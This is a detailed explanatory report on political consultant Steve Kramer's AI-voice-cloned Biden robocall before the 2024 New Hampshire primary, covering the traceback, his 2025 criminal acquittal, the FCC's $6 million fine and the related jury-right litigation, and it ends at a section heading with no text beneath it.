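# Steve Kramer and the fake Biden robocall: the New Hampshire prosecution, the 2025 acquittal and the civil penalties

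## How the fake Biden call was made, sent and traced

Steve Kramer is an American political consultant who arranged thousands of phone calls to New Hampshire voters two days before the state's presidential primary of 23 January 2024. The calls played an AI-generated imitation of President Joe Biden's voice and urged people not to vote. Kramer admitted arranging the calls, but in June 2025 a jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcasting in the US, had already fined him $6 million, and a federal court later ordered him to pay damages to three voters.

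### The disputed primary

New Hampshire law requires the state to hold its presidential primary before any other state. But the Democratic National Committee (DNC), which sets the party's primary calendar, put South Carolina first for 2024 at Biden's request. Biden wrote to the DNC that voters of colour should have a say much earlier in the process, Michigan Public (2023) reported. South Carolina, where the Democratic electorate is largely Black, had also revived his campaign in 2020. New Hampshire's secretary of state, David Scanlan, followed state law and set the primary for 23 January, eleven days before South Carolina's.

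The DNC responded by stripping New Hampshire of its convention delegates for the time being, and Biden kept his name off the ballot. On 5 January the DNC's rules committee sent the state party a letter reminding it of an earlier instruction to "educate the public" that the primary was "meaningless". The state's attorney general, John Formella, regarded the letter as unlawful voter suppression. Three days later he ordered the committee to cease and desist, and announced the order in the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Unlawful Voter Suppression Cease-and-Desist Order* (2024). The dispute over whether the primary was a real election came up again at Kramer's trial.

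Biden's local supporters meanwhile asked Democrats to write his name on the ballot. A super PAC, a political committee that can raise unlimited sums as long as it stays independent of the candidate, collected about $1.5 million for the effort, according to the Florida public broadcaster WUFT (2024). Biden won with 79,100 votes, or 63.8%, against 24,377 for Dean Phillips, a Minnesota congressman challenging him for the nomination. But a write-in campaign depends on committed supporters turning out, and Kramer called likely Democratic voters.

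### The recording

Kramer had years of experience with robocalls, automated phone calls that play a recorded or artificial voice. The fake Biden robocall was unusual because it used voice cloning, in which AI software generates speech that sounds like a particular person. The result was a deepfake, a recording in which someone appears to say something they never said. Kramer also used caller ID spoofing, which makes a call display a number other than the caller's own.

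The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), which made Kramer's fine final, gives the most detailed account of how he put the call together. FCC staff drew on emails, text messages, company records and a recorded interview that Kramer gave to federal and state investigators on 29 February 2024. Kramer never gave the agency a substantive reply to the proposed fine, so its view of his motives went unchallenged there. The sequence of events is better supported, since most of it comes from his own messages and answers.

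Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans street magician who specialises in card tricks and does some digital work, made the recording. In the Associated Press' *Magician says political consultant hired him to create AI robocall* (2024), Carpenter says that he had met Kramer the previous year through mutual acquaintances and that his first job for him was a fake recording of the Republican senator Lindsey Graham. The League of Women Voters' *First Amended Complaint* (2024), filed in the voters' lawsuit against Kramer, alleges that in September 2023 he sent a robocall in Graham's voice to 300 likely Republican voters in South Carolina, asking whom they supported, and later claimed a response rate four times that of a generic automated voice. It also alleges that he was offering AI robocalls to potential clients around that time. If these allegations are true, Kramer had some evidence before the New Hampshire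 call that people are more likely to respond to a familiar voice.

At 8:57 a.m. on Saturday 20 January, Kramer emailed Carpenter a script. Kramer told investigators that he had written it himself and had included the word "malarkey" because it was Biden's "signature catchphrase". Carpenter ran the text through speech software on the website of the company ElevenLabs and sent back two versions at 10:13. The FCC relied on an analysis by the audio-security firm Pindrop and reporting by NBC News to identify the software. Kramer's father paid Carpenter $150 that day in two transfers through the payment app Venmo. Kramer said his father kept track of such payments for the business.

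Carpenter told the Associated Press that he believed Kramer worked for the Biden campaign, and that Kramer had presented the job as a way to save Biden a trip to a recording studio. Kramer has also said that Carpenter did not know how the audio would be used.

The voice began by announcing Tuesday's primary, then complained that Republicans were trying to get Democratic and nonpartisan voters to vote in theirs, adding, "What a bunch of malarkey." It told listeners, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election", and warned that voting on Tuesday would only help the Republicans elect Donald Trump again. Near the end it repeated the point: "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday."

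The script only implied, through the word "save", that voting in the primary would use up a voter's vote in November. The FCC still read the line as a false statement about eligibility, because Americans can vote in both a primary and the general election that follows.

### The calls

Kramer booked the calls before he had a recording to play. On Friday 19 January he asked Voice Broadcasting Corp., a Texas company that sells automated calling, to make about 25,000 robocalls on Sunday night. According to the voters' complaint, he had been a client since 2010. On Saturday he sent the company a list of names and numbers, in a file whose title described them as Democrats who had voted in the 2020 presidential primary. He sent the audio about half an hour later. The calls were to start at 6:15 p.m. on Sunday and finish by 8:45, and the message was to play both to people who picked up and to answering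 machines.

Kramer told investigators he wanted the caller ID to show a New Hampshire area code because people there are more likely to answer a call from their own state. He also wanted the number to belong to someone connected with the Biden write-in campaign. He looked up the federal filings of Granite for America, a super PAC behind that campaign, and took the phone number of its treasurer, Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party. It was her personal mobile number. On Sunday he instructed Voice Broadcasting to display it. With his permission, the company also added a closing sentence, the only one not in the imitation Biden voice, which told listeners to call Sullivan's number if they wanted no more calls.

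Voice Broadcasting placed 9,581 calls that evening, the last at 7:12 p.m. That count, which the FCC adopted, comes from the records of Life Corporation, whose equipment Voice Broadcasting used. The call-monitoring service Nomorobo had estimated between 5,000 and 25,000 calls, and Kramer spoke of 5,000.

Sullivan heard from the first confused recipient at about 6:17 p.m. and thought little of it. By around eight, while she was out at dinner, she had received ten more calls from numbers she did not know. She called one back, and the woman who answered said that President Biden had called her, that the caller ID showed the name of Sullivan's husband (the phone account is in his name), and that she wanted to be taken off the list. Sullivan went home and spent the time until the polls closed trying to correct the message. On Monday morning she reported the calls to the attorney general's office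 at the New Hampshire Department of Justice, which issued a warning the same day. *Voter Suppression Robocall Complaint to Election Law Unit* (2024) advised voters to disregard the message entirely and explained that they could vote in both elections.

### The traceback

A spoofed number hides the caller from the person who answers, but the phone companies that carry a call have records of who passed it to them. A traceback follows those records back to the source, one company at a time. In the United States, a consortium called the Industry Traceback Group does this work. Nomorobo and a similar service, YouMail, helped identify the robocalls, and the attorney general's Election Law Unit then asked the consortium to trace them.

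The calls were first traced to Lingo Telecom, which had put many of them onto the public phone network. Lingo named Life Corporation, a Texas company, as the customer that had sent them. Life told the FCC that Voice Broadcasting had used its services and equipment, and that Kramer was Voice Broadcasting's client. Life and Voice Broadcasting have common ownership and control, and the voters' complaint lists both at the same address in Arlington, Texas.

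Lingo did more than carry the calls. Since 2021 most US phone companies have had to sign internet-based calls under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, which attaches a grade to the caller ID. With an A, the company vouches that it knows its customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number. A B means that it knows the customer but has not verified the number, and a C means that it has no relationship with the caller. Companies that handle the call later use the grade to help decide whether to block it or flag it as suspicious.

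Lingo gave an A to all 3,978 of the calls that the FCC traced to it. According to the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024), which proposed a fine for the company, Lingo based that grade on a one-page form from July 2021 in which Life certified that it would identify its own customers and had a verified association with the numbers they used. Nobody at Lingo checked whether Life or its client had any right to Sullivan's number. Lingo first told the FCC that a switch had signed the calls "inadvertently", but a month later it defended the grade as company policy. Under the FCC's *Order* (2024), which settled the matter for $1 million, Lingo admitted that it had relied only on Life's certification, its own past research into Life and Life's 16 years of calling patterns.

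In May 2024 Lingo told the FCC that it had given an A-level attestation to 13,235 calls from Life that showed Sullivan's number, more than Life had reported for the entire operation. The FCC had no time to check the figure before it proposed the fine, and it kept the count at 9,581 in its final decision on Kramer.

On 6 February, two weeks after the primary, Formella publicly named Life and a businessman, Walter Monk, as the source of the calls and announced a cease-and-desist order against Life under the state's voter suppression law (New Hampshire Department of Justice, *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update*, 2024). The FCC sent Lingo a cease-and-desist letter the same day. It also notified all other US phone companies that they could refuse Lingo's traffic if Lingo failed to deal with illegal robocalls within 48 hours. Lingo had by then suspended its service to Life. Neither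 company replied when New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) asked for comment.

Formella would not discuss whether Life had been working for someone else. The FCC cites Life's subpoena response of 7 February as its evidence that Kramer was the client. The public learned his name from a different source sixteen days later.

Kramer later said that the companies "had no idea" what he was doing, but the plaintiffs in the voters' lawsuit alleged that Voice Broadcasting had no procedures to stop clients from unlawfully spoofing numbers. Its staff had added a sentence to the recording.

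### Kramer's admission

The morning after the robocalls, Kramer texted Carpenter a link to a news story about them with the message "Shhhhhhh". Carpenter called him immediately. Carpenter told the Associated Press that Kramer made light of the matter and told him to "just delete all the emails, act like nothing happened". In a declaration for the voters' lawsuit, Carpenter also said Kramer had assured him that nobody could trace the robocall because it was spoofed.

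Kramer stayed silent for a month. Carpenter grew nervous when he heard about the criminal investigation and went to NBC News, which published his story on 23 February, backed by text messages and payment records. Carpenter told the Associated Press that day, "I created the gun. I didn't shoot it." Kramer admitted he was behind the call in a written statement on Sunday 25 February, as reported in Axios' *Democratic operative says he's behind fake Biden robocall* (2024). He gave interviews on Monday 26 February, the date the FCC uses for his public acceptance of responsibility.

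Kramer said he had intended the call as a warning, the Associated Press reporter Holly Ramer wrote in *The voice in a robocall sounded like Biden* (2024). He said he had worried since the 2022 midterm elections that campaigns and political committees would use AI harmfully, and he thought regulators were moving too slowly. He picked the Sunday before the primary because even people with little interest in politics would be paying attention. He estimated that he had spent about $500 and generated $5 million worth of media coverage. He said he had meant to keep quiet until after South Carolina's primary in late February, but Carpenter spoke first.

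Parts of the record fit this account. Kramer told investigators that he chose Sullivan partly for her media contacts and expected her to "blow it up", which suggests that he wanted the call to be noticed. But he gave this explanation only after Carpenter had exposed him. A plan to confess later would explain the month of silence, but it fits less well with his telling Carpenter to delete the emails. The FCC gave him no credit for the stated motive and cited his public justification as evidence that he lacked remorse.

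Kramer had been working for Biden's rival, Phillips, which also raised suspicion that the Phillips campaign was behind the call. The campaign had paid him $260,000 in December and January, which it said was for help getting on the ballot in New York and Pennsylvania. Its spokeswoman, Katie Dolan, condemned the calls and said that if Kramer was involved, he had acted "of his own volition". Kramer also said that the campaign knew nothing about the robocall and that his contract with Phillips was a separate matter. The FCC did not identify anyone else as having ordered the call.

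### Whether the call changed turnout

The FCC concluded that the calls had interfered with the primary, but it did not identify any voter who stayed home because of them or estimate how many votes were lost. The recipients who appear in the voters' complaint reacted in different ways. Gail Huntley thought the voice was Biden's and only later realised the call was fake. James Fieseher listened for 15 to 20 seconds, realised that the president would hardly urge him not to vote, and hung up. Nancy Marashio and Patricia Gingrich also thought it sounded like Biden but did not believe the message. However, Marashio was a longtime member of the League of Women Voters and Gingrich chaired her town's Democrats, so their reactions are a poor guide to how less involved voters responded.

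Kramer disputes that he suppressed turnout and points to Biden's easy win. That is a weak argument, since Biden could have won easily and still lost some votes to the call. The call could not have changed the winner, because Biden finished 54,723 votes ahead of Phillips, more than five times the number of calls in Life's records. Its effect on turnout is otherwise unknown.

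## The criminal charges, the defence and the acquittal

New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer under two state laws, one against voter suppression and one against impersonating a candidate. Neither requires proof that the deception worked, so prosecutors did not have to show that the robocall had kept anyone from voting. Legislators had last amended these laws in 2008 and 2009, long before the technology existed to clone a president's voice for $150, as a magician did for this robocall.

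### The two offences

The New Hampshire General Court's *Bribing; Intimidation; Suppression*, section 659:40 of the state's statutes, defines voter suppression as "knowingly attempting to prevent or deter" someone else from voting or registering to vote on the basis of "fraudulent, deceptive, misleading, or spurious grounds or information". Prosecutors therefore had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that Kramer knowingly tried to stop or discourage someone from voting, and that he used deceptive grounds or information to do it. One example in the section is trying to induce someone not to vote with information that the speaker knows to be false or misleading. The offence is a class B felony, and each count carried up to seven years in prison.

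Under this law, an attempt to deter someone from voting is itself the full crime, whereas many criminal laws treat an attempt as a lesser offence. Kramer could therefore be guilty even if a voter he tried to deter recognised the fake at once and voted anyway. He cited Biden's comfortable win in his own favour, but it had no bearing on his guilt.

The other offence is narrower. Section 666:7-a, the New Hampshire General Court's *Impersonation of Candidates*, covers anyone who places a telephone call and in it "falsely represents himself or herself as a candidate for office". The offence is a misdemeanour, and each count against Kramer carried up to a year in jail. The attorney general can also seek a civil penalty of up to $1,000 per violation.

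That wording most obviously fits someone who phones people while pretending to be a candidate. Kramer neither dialled the calls nor spoke in them, so prosecutors alleged that he had broken the law either by his own conduct or through someone whose conduct he was legally accountable for. Criminal law generally allows this, since otherwise people could escape liability by having an unwitting contractor act for them.

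### From 26 charges to 22

The attorney general's office announced on 23 May 2024 that it had charged Kramer with one felony and one misdemeanour for each of thirteen of the people who received the call. Five of the thirteen lived in Rockingham County, three in Belknap, three in Grafton and two in Merrimack, according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024).

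County grand juries returned the felony indictments, according to Vermont Public's *Political operative linked to AI Biden robocalls facing charges in NH* (2024). The misdemeanours needed no grand jury, and prosecutors filed them directly in a document called an information. The attorney general's office prosecuted the cases in all four counties.

Prosecutors gave three alternative grounds in the indictments for calling the message deceptive: it "disguised the source of the call", it used an artificial voice of a candidate, or it "provided misleading information", according to excerpts in a CNN report republished by the television station KION. Only the third ground depended on what listeners understood by "save your vote". To convict on any of these grounds, jurors also had to find that Kramer was trying to deter people from voting.

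Kramer first appeared in court in Belknap County on 5 June 2024. Assistant Attorney General Brendan O'Donnell persuaded the court to require $10,000 in cash bail, arguing that Kramer travelled frequently and had homes in several states. His lawyer, Thomas Reid, replied that Kramer had never missed a court date (Ramer, 2024, *Fake AI-generated Biden robocalls creator makes first court appearance*).

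By the time of the trial, Kramer faced 11 felony and 11 misdemeanour charges. In September 2024 the Belknap Superior Court docket, *State v. Steven Kramer* (2024), listed the Grafton and Rockingham cases as consolidated with Belknap's, but listed two Merrimack cases only as cross-references. The consolidated cases covered three recipients in Belknap, three in Grafton and five in Rockingham, which matches the 11 charges of each type. The two pairs of Merrimack charges therefore appear to have stayed out of the joint trial, although the docket does not show why or what became of them.

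Some accounts get the charges wrong. In *Political Operative Acquitted in AI Biden Robocall Case*, for example, Werner (2025) counted 22 felonies, but half of the 22 charges were misdemeanours. Nobody accused Kramer of bribery, but the docket labels the felony "Bribing Voter Suppression" because the same section of the statutes also covers bribing voters.

### The judge's rulings before the trial

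For his main defence, Kramer wanted to argue that New Hampshire's primary was a meaningless straw poll because the DNC had refused to sanction it. Prosecutors asked Judge Elizabeth Leonard to exclude that argument from the trial, saying the party's position was irrelevant and could confuse the jury.

Leonard refused in March 2025. She ruled that the party's conduct, and Kramer's understanding of it, could help explain his motive and intent, according to Ramer in *Consultant behind AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden goes on trial in New Hampshire*. The felony depends on what a defendant was knowingly trying to do, so he can offer evidence of what he believed at the time, even if he was wrong.

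The judge granted a different request from the prosecution, to accept as fact that the state had held its presidential primary, as defined by law, on 23 January 2024. Jurors would learn of this but would not have to accept it.

Lawyers call it judicial notice when a judge recognises a fact that is not open to reasonable dispute, so that neither side has to prove it. In a civil trial, jurors must normally treat such a fact as settled. But a criminal defendant has a constitutional right to have the jury decide every element of the charge. The state had accused Kramer of trying to deter people from voting in a particular election, so if Leonard had ordered jurors to find that this election took place, she would have decided part of the case against him herself.

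The two rulings required jurors to make a difficult distinction. They could consider the DNC dispute as evidence of what Kramer was thinking, but the court told them that the primary had been lawful. Reid's arguments went beyond his client's state of mind.

### Whether the primary was a real election

The trial opened on Thursday 5 June 2025 at the Belknap County courthouse in Laconia. O'Donnell told jurors that the case was about a "brazen attack" on the integrity of the primary. Reid said the DNC's decision to block the state's delegates "was a brazen attack on your primary" and that Kramer was not responsible for it. He also said his client didn't see the primary as "a real election, because it wasn't."

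That sentence contains two defences. If the primary was not an election, the suppression law might not apply to it. If it was an election but Kramer sincerely thought otherwise, the law would apply, and the question would be whether he had meant to deter anyone from voting in an election.

The claim that the law did not apply is the weaker of the two. State law required the primary, the secretary of state scheduled it, and voters cast ballots in it. The statute prohibits deterring people from "voting" and does not require that the election award delegates or have a national party's approval. The New Hampshire Department of Justice had taken this position before the robocall, when Attorney General Formella ordered the DNC's rules committee to stop calling the primary "meaningless" and said the label was false whether or not the party awarded delegates.

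Formella's cease-and-desist order to the DNC was awkward for the prosecution, however. He had accused the committee of violating the same paragraph of the law as Kramer, who faced decades in prison. There are good reasons to treat the two differently, since the committee wrote to the state party under its own name, while Kramer called thousands of voters using someone else's voice and phone number. But a juror who already resented the DNC might have wondered why only Kramer was on trial.

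The defence called Secretary of State David Scanlan on Tuesday 10 June and asked him about the party's response to the primary. Litterst reported in *Secretary of State Scanlan testifies in trial of man accused* that Scanlan said the primary was designed to elect delegates to the national convention, and that it was up to the national party whether to accept them. His answer fitted the prosecutors' distinction between the state's election and the party's decision about delegates, but it could also help the defence, because the DNC had refused to honour the purpose he described.

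The DNC later dropped its threat and seated New Hampshire's delegates, but only after the state party held a separate contest in April. Nobody could be sure of that outcome when the calls went out. Kramer testified that voters were disenfranchised at the time.

Whether he believed that the primary did not count is harder to test. He had just been working for Phillips, who was competing in it, though the campaign said his work was only in other states. The recording also did not include the argument Reid made in court. It did not mention the DNC or the delegates, and it blamed Republicans.

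### Whether the call told people not to vote

Reid described the robocall as Kramer's "opinion and commentary" on the DNC's decision. He also argued that the message never told anyone not to vote, which was literally true. The voice asked people to "save" their vote and said it would make a difference in November, "not this Tuesday".

O'Donnell responded by calling people who had heard the robocall. The first half-dozen prosecution witnesses contradicted Reid's reading of it, Ramer reported. One of them, Theodore Bosen, a retired lawyer from Berlin, New Hampshire, asked, "How else would one take it?" He said he was horrified that anyone would try to influence the vote in an election.

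The witnesses' argument was stronger. The statute covers attempts to deter people with misleading information and does not require an explicit instruction to stay at home. Advice to save a vote only makes sense if voting now would limit the voter's ability to vote later, and the New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024) had told voters at the time that it would not.

Even if the message was an opinion, it misled listeners about whose opinion it was, because they heard it from what sounded like the president. People are free to say that a primary is pointless, and many in the Democratic Party had said so, but Kramer did not present the view as his own. Prosecutors had listed this in the indictments as one of the grounds for deception.

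### Whether Kramer impersonated a candidate

Reid contested the misdemeanour charges by pointing out that the message did not include Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary.

The absence of Biden's name from the recording is a weak defence, because the law prohibits falsely representing oneself as a candidate and does not require the caller to give a name. The recording used a voice like Biden's and a catchphrase Kramer had chosen because it was associated with Biden. It convinced at least one of the people who phoned Kathy Sullivan, whose number Kramer had displayed as the caller's.

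Biden's status was a more serious problem for the state. Prosecutors could point out that the law refers to "a candidate for office" and does not require the candidate's name to be on the ballot in the election at issue. Biden was running for re-election as president, and New Hampshire Democrats were writing in his name. Still, criminal courts usually read an unclear offence in the defendant's favour, and jurors who thought "candidate" meant someone who had entered the primary would have had a reason to acquit.

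Prosecutors also had to persuade jurors to attribute other people's actions to Kramer, because Carpenter had generated the voice and a calling company had placed the calls. However, Reid's reported arguments focused on Biden's name and candidacy, and Kramer openly admitted organising the operation.

### Kramer's testimony and the evidence of concealment

Kramer testified on Wednesday 11 June. He said he had been getting frequent calls from people using AI in campaigns and the lack of regulation worried him, so he made it his New Year's resolution to act. "This is going to be my one good deed this year," he recalled thinking, according to Newsday's *Consultant on trial for AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden*. He told jurors he had no regrets and that his actions had probably led several states to regulate AI. When Reid asked whether he had done anything illegal, he said he was positive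 he had not.

Kramer also testified that he chose New Hampshire because a cheap call two days before the primary, made by someone with "no experience at all with artificial intelligence", would get people's attention (WMUR, *Man found not guilty on all charges at trial over AI robocalls*, 2025). He then corrected "primary" to "preference event".

Kramer's claim of inexperience is hard to reconcile with the fake Lindsey Graham recording that Carpenter says he made for Kramer in 2023. If Kramer also sent out a robocall in Graham's voice, as the voters' complaint alleges, he had already tried the technique on voters without saying it was a warning.

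O'Donnell told jurors that Kramer's behaviour showed he "knew it was wrong and was trying to get away with it". Kramer had used his father's online banking account to pay Carpenter, and had made up the name of a "client" when he emailed a company involved in sending the calls. He contacted the authorities only after Carpenter had identified him publicly and investigators had begun to trace the calls to him.

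The invented client is probably the strongest of these points. Kramer had given innocent explanations for the payment through his father and for his month of silence. It is less clear why someone who planned to confess would need a fictitious client in private business emails, where the false name could also mislead anyone who later examined the company's records.

Sullivan testified on the same day as Kramer. She said she had been confused and then outraged when she learned of the calls, and had concluded that someone was trying to suppress the vote for Biden. Months later Kramer phoned her and said he had used her number because he knew she would contact law enforcement and the media, and that he had wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. She did not believe him. Her disbelief proves little about his motive, but his call to her was useful to the defence because someone who hopes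 to suppress votes quietly has no reason to pick a number whose owner will call the police. But jurors had only Kramer's word, given after his exposure, that this was why he chose it.

The state party's current chair had testified on Monday 9 June, according to WMUR's list of its trial coverage.

A sincere wish to warn the public would not have been a complete defence. The suppression law has no exception for good motives, and a person can try to keep voters at home in order to show how easily AI can do it. But Kramer's motive was relevant to what he was attempting. If he wanted only news coverage and believed that no real votes were at stake, jurors could doubt that he was trying to deter anyone. Prosecutors could reply that he had sent thousands of likely Democratic voters a persuasive message that did not reveal it was a demonstration. He could have shown journalists the recording without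 calling any voters.

### The verdict and its legal effect

On Friday 13 June 2025 the jury found Kramer not guilty on all 22 counts. Prosecutors had been due to cross-examine him the day before, so the jurors cannot have deliberated for much more than a day.

Formella thanked the jurors and said that his office's commitment to enforcing election laws "remains steadfast". He added that the office would keep working on the challenges that AI and other new technologies pose for elections. He did not criticise the verdict in his statement.

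The jury gave no reasons, because a general verdict consists only of "guilty" or "not guilty" on each count. Ramer, in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, summarised the defence's arguments about the straw poll and Biden's candidacy, then wrote that jurors "apparently agreed". That is a reasonable guess, but the jurors did not have to share a reason for their unanimous verdict.

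The argument that the primary was not a real election could by itself explain all 22 acquittals. Jurors who accepted it could conclude that there was no election for Kramer to keep people away from, and no race in which Biden was a candidate. But they may instead have had a separate doubt about each offence, believing that Kramer wanted publicity more than he wanted to deter voters, and that the impersonation law did not fit a recording that never named Biden. Or they may have thought the state had proved its case and acquitted him anyway, because they blamed the DNC or found the possible sentence excessive. Juries have the power to do this, and Reid had encouraged these jurors to direct their anger at the party.

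The acquittal means that the state failed to persuade this jury beyond reasonable doubt. It did not establish that the robocall was lawful or that the primary was not an election.

The state could not appeal the acquittal because the US Constitution's ban on double jeopardy prevents prosecutors from retrying someone for an offence after a jury has acquitted them, even if the judge made a mistake that helped the defence. No higher court could therefore decide in this case whether Leonard should have admitted the DNC evidence, or whether a write-in contender counts as a candidate under the impersonation law.

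The verdict did not set a precedent, because a jury decides only the case in front of it, and binding precedent comes from appeal courts' rulings on questions of law. New Hampshire prosecutors could charge the next person who sends such a call under the same two statutes. That defendant would find Kramer's main argument much harder to use, because it depended on a dispute between the state and the DNC over one primary. A general election does not need a national party's approval, and the candidates are normally on the ballot.

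After the acquittal, officials said the FCC's $6 million penalty still stood, WMUR reported. Kramer later told the Associated Press that he had never responded to the voters' lawsuit because he was "already acquitted on 22 counts" (*Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*). But an acquittal is no defence to a civil claim, which has a lower standard of proof.

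## The $6 million federal fine and the voters' lawsuit

The civil cases against Kramer relied on different laws from the two under which the jury acquitted him. The FCC fined him under the Truth in Caller ID Act, a federal law against caller ID spoofing. Three voters and two branches of the League of Women Voters, which registers and advises voters, sued him in federal court under laws on voter intimidation and political calls.

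### What the FCC had to show

The Truth in Caller ID Act makes it illegal to cause a caller ID service to knowingly transmit misleading or inaccurate information "with the intent to defraud, cause harm, or wrongfully obtain anything of value". The FCC therefore had to show that the displayed number was misleading or inaccurate, that Kramer knew it, and that he had at least one of those aims.

The first two points were easy to establish because Kramer had chosen Kathy Sullivan's number and told Voice Broadcasting to display it. He did not place the calls, but the FCC's rules also cover people who indirectly cause a false caller ID to appear.

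The violation was spoofing Sullivan's number, so Kramer would have broken this law even if a human impressionist had read the script. Using a cloned voice would not have broken it if the calls had come from Kramer's own number. But the FCC treated the AI voice as evidence of Kramer's intent.

To decide whether he intended to defraud, the FCC considered whether he had knowingly made a false statement about an important fact in order to deceive. That test covers most of the traditional legal definition of fraud, which normally also requires a victim who acted on the lie. The FCC does not require such a victim under this Act, so it did not have to find a voter who had stayed home.

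The FCC identified three false claims that the call conveyed: that Biden had recorded it, that voting in the primary would prevent people from voting in November, and that calling Sullivan's number would take them off the list. Kramer's lawyer could dispute the second because the script only implied it. The other two were plainly untrue, although Voice Broadcasting had added the sentence about the list.

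The FCC also found that Kramer intended to harm both the voters and Sullivan. He told investigators that automated calls always draw a response, including complaints, and that he normally asked campaigns for a line that would not get tied up. He therefore knew that people would call Sullivan's phone in response. The agency has long counted unwanted callbacks to the owner of a spoofed number as harm.

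Kramer's explanation that he picked Sullivan because she would alert the police and the media helped him at the criminal trial. Under the Truth in Caller ID Act, the same explanation comes close to admitting that he meant to cause her trouble. The FCC could rely on that harm even if he never wanted to keep anyone from voting and even if, as he argued, the primary was not a real election.

### How the FCC arrived at $6 million

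The FCC started from $1,000 per call, the amount it had used in earlier cases of mass spoofing, and doubled it because Kramer's conduct was so serious. Its staff then checked 3,000 of the 9,581 calls and confirmed that each had displayed Sullivan's number. At $2,000 per call, the total was $6 million.

The legal maximum was $14,067 per call, about seven times the $2,000 per call that the FCC fined Kramer. At the maximum, the fine would have been $42.2 million for the 3,000 verified calls and about $134.8 million for all 9,581 calls. At $2,000 per call, a fine for all the calls would have been $19.2 million. The FCC said it used a sample because checking every call can take a long time, and a fine based on some of them can be large enough to punish and deter.

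The FCC doubled the base amount because it considered the violations intentional, egregious and substantially harmful. It added that Kramer's misuse of AI justified a higher penalty "as a matter of justice", but it did not specify how much of the fine was for the cloned voice.

Kramer had publicly defended the call by comparing himself to someone from a security agency who gets through airport security to expose its flaws, but nobody had authorised him to run a test on voters. Loyaan Egal, the head of the FCC's Enforcement Bureau, rejected his explanation as self-serving at the meeting where the commissioners approved the fine, according to CyberScoop's *FCC hits operative behind New Hampshire robocall with $6 million fine*. Egal said Kramer had set out to deceive people about both the voice they heard and the number on their screens.

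The FCC proposed the fine in May 2024, and Kramer confirmed by email that he had received the notice. He could have disputed the facts or asked for a reduction, and the law requires the agency to consider a person's ability to pay. But he sent no substantive answer. On 26 September the commissioners adopted the forfeiture order for the full amount.

### Lingo's settlement

The FCC proposed a separate $2 million fine for Lingo Telecom, the phone company that had given the calls the highest caller ID grade. The FCC (2024) said when it announced Kramer's proposed fine that the grade made other companies less likely to detect that the number might be spoofed.

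Lingo settled in August 2024 for half that sum. It also agreed to investigate more thoroughly both its customers and the companies that pass calls to it, and to follow strict procedures for authenticating caller ID. These requirements addressed the weak customer checks that Kramer had exploited.

Commissioner Nathan Simington, a Republican, objected to the Lingo case, arguing that the FCC had never set formal standards for how companies must apply the grading system and that Lingo had "probably complied with industry standards". Stimson reported in *FCC Levies $6 Million Fine for Election Interference Deepfake Robocalls* that Simington thought the agency was using a penalty to create a new rule. He had a point about fair warning, because a company should be able to find out what checks the law expects before it faces a fine. But Life's general certification from 2021 was weak evidence for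 the highest grade.

### Simington's dissent and the right to a jury

All five FCC commissioners had voted to propose Kramer's fine, but Simington dissented when the commission made it final. Stimson reported that Simington dissented for reasons he had already given, which were unrelated to Kramer.

In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, could not keep imposing penalties for securities fraud in its own proceedings, without a jury. The court held that this practice violated the Seventh Amendment, which preserves the right to a jury in many civil cases.

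The FCC does not use juries either. In early September it released an order fining broadcasters more than $3 million for showing Hot Wheels advertisements during a Hot Wheels children's programme. Simington wrote in his dissent that he was "obligated to dissent from any decision purporting to impose a monetary forfeiture" until the agency had worked out the limits of its power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Supreme Court's Jarkesy Ruling Popping up in FCC Enforcement Actions* (2024). Brendan Carr, the other Republican commissioner, had expressed similar doubts in the toy case but voted for Kramer's fine when it came up three weeks later.

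The FCC's majority replied that its fines work differently because the Justice Department has to sue to collect an unpaid fine, and the person fined can then have a jury trial. Some lawyers predicted that courts would reject this argument because the department does not pursue every unpaid fine, as Communications Daily's *Simington Vows Dissent From All Cash Forfeitures Post-Jarkesy in Kidvid Fine Opposition* (2024) reported.

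The dispute reached the Supreme Court through two much larger fines. The FCC had ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for failing to protect customers' location data. Both companies paid and then appealed. One federal appeals court threw out AT&T's fine because the FCC had found the facts and decided the punishment before any jury could be involved. Another upheld Verizon's fine, reasoning that the FCC's order did not by itself force the company to pay.

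On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the orders were constitutional because they "did not create an obligation to pay". The FCC cannot seize property to collect a fine, and an unpaid fine earns no interest. The agency also may not hold an unpaid order against someone in its other proceedings unless a court has ordered payment. In *Jarkesy*, by contrast, the SEC could take its penalties directly from a person's wages or tax refund.

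Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the court about the Seventh Amendment. He dissented because he thought the companies had paid in the honest belief that they had to, and he would have refunded their money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026).

### What the ruling means for Kramer's fine

The FCC used the same procedure against Kramer, so the decision answers Simington's constitutional objection to the fine. It also makes it much less certain that Kramer will pay the $6 million than it sounded in 2024, when FCC chair Jessica Rosenworcel warned people who make such calls that "we will find you and you will pay". The forfeiture order gave Kramer 30 days to pay, with no separate penalty for missing the deadline. If he didn't pay, the FCC could refer the case to the Justice Department, which could choose whether to sue.

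The department has five years from the date of the order, until late September 2029, to bring such a case. At trial, the government would have to prove the spoofing and Kramer's intent to a new jury, and the FCC's findings would carry no weight. Kramer could also challenge the agency's reading of the law, even though he never answered its notice.

The government would have strong evidence, since Kramer left emails about the number and explained his choice in a recorded interview. It would also face a lower standard of proof than New Hampshire's prosecutors, who had to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt. But one jury has already acquitted Kramer, and a federal jury might also sympathise with his claim that he was giving a warning.

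The Congressional Research Service says more people may now decline to pay FCC fines and wait to see whether the government sues. It notes that phone companies have reasons to pay, such as protecting their reputation and not antagonising their main regulator. These reasons matter less to Kramer, a political consultant who has already defended his conduct in public.

### The voters' four claims

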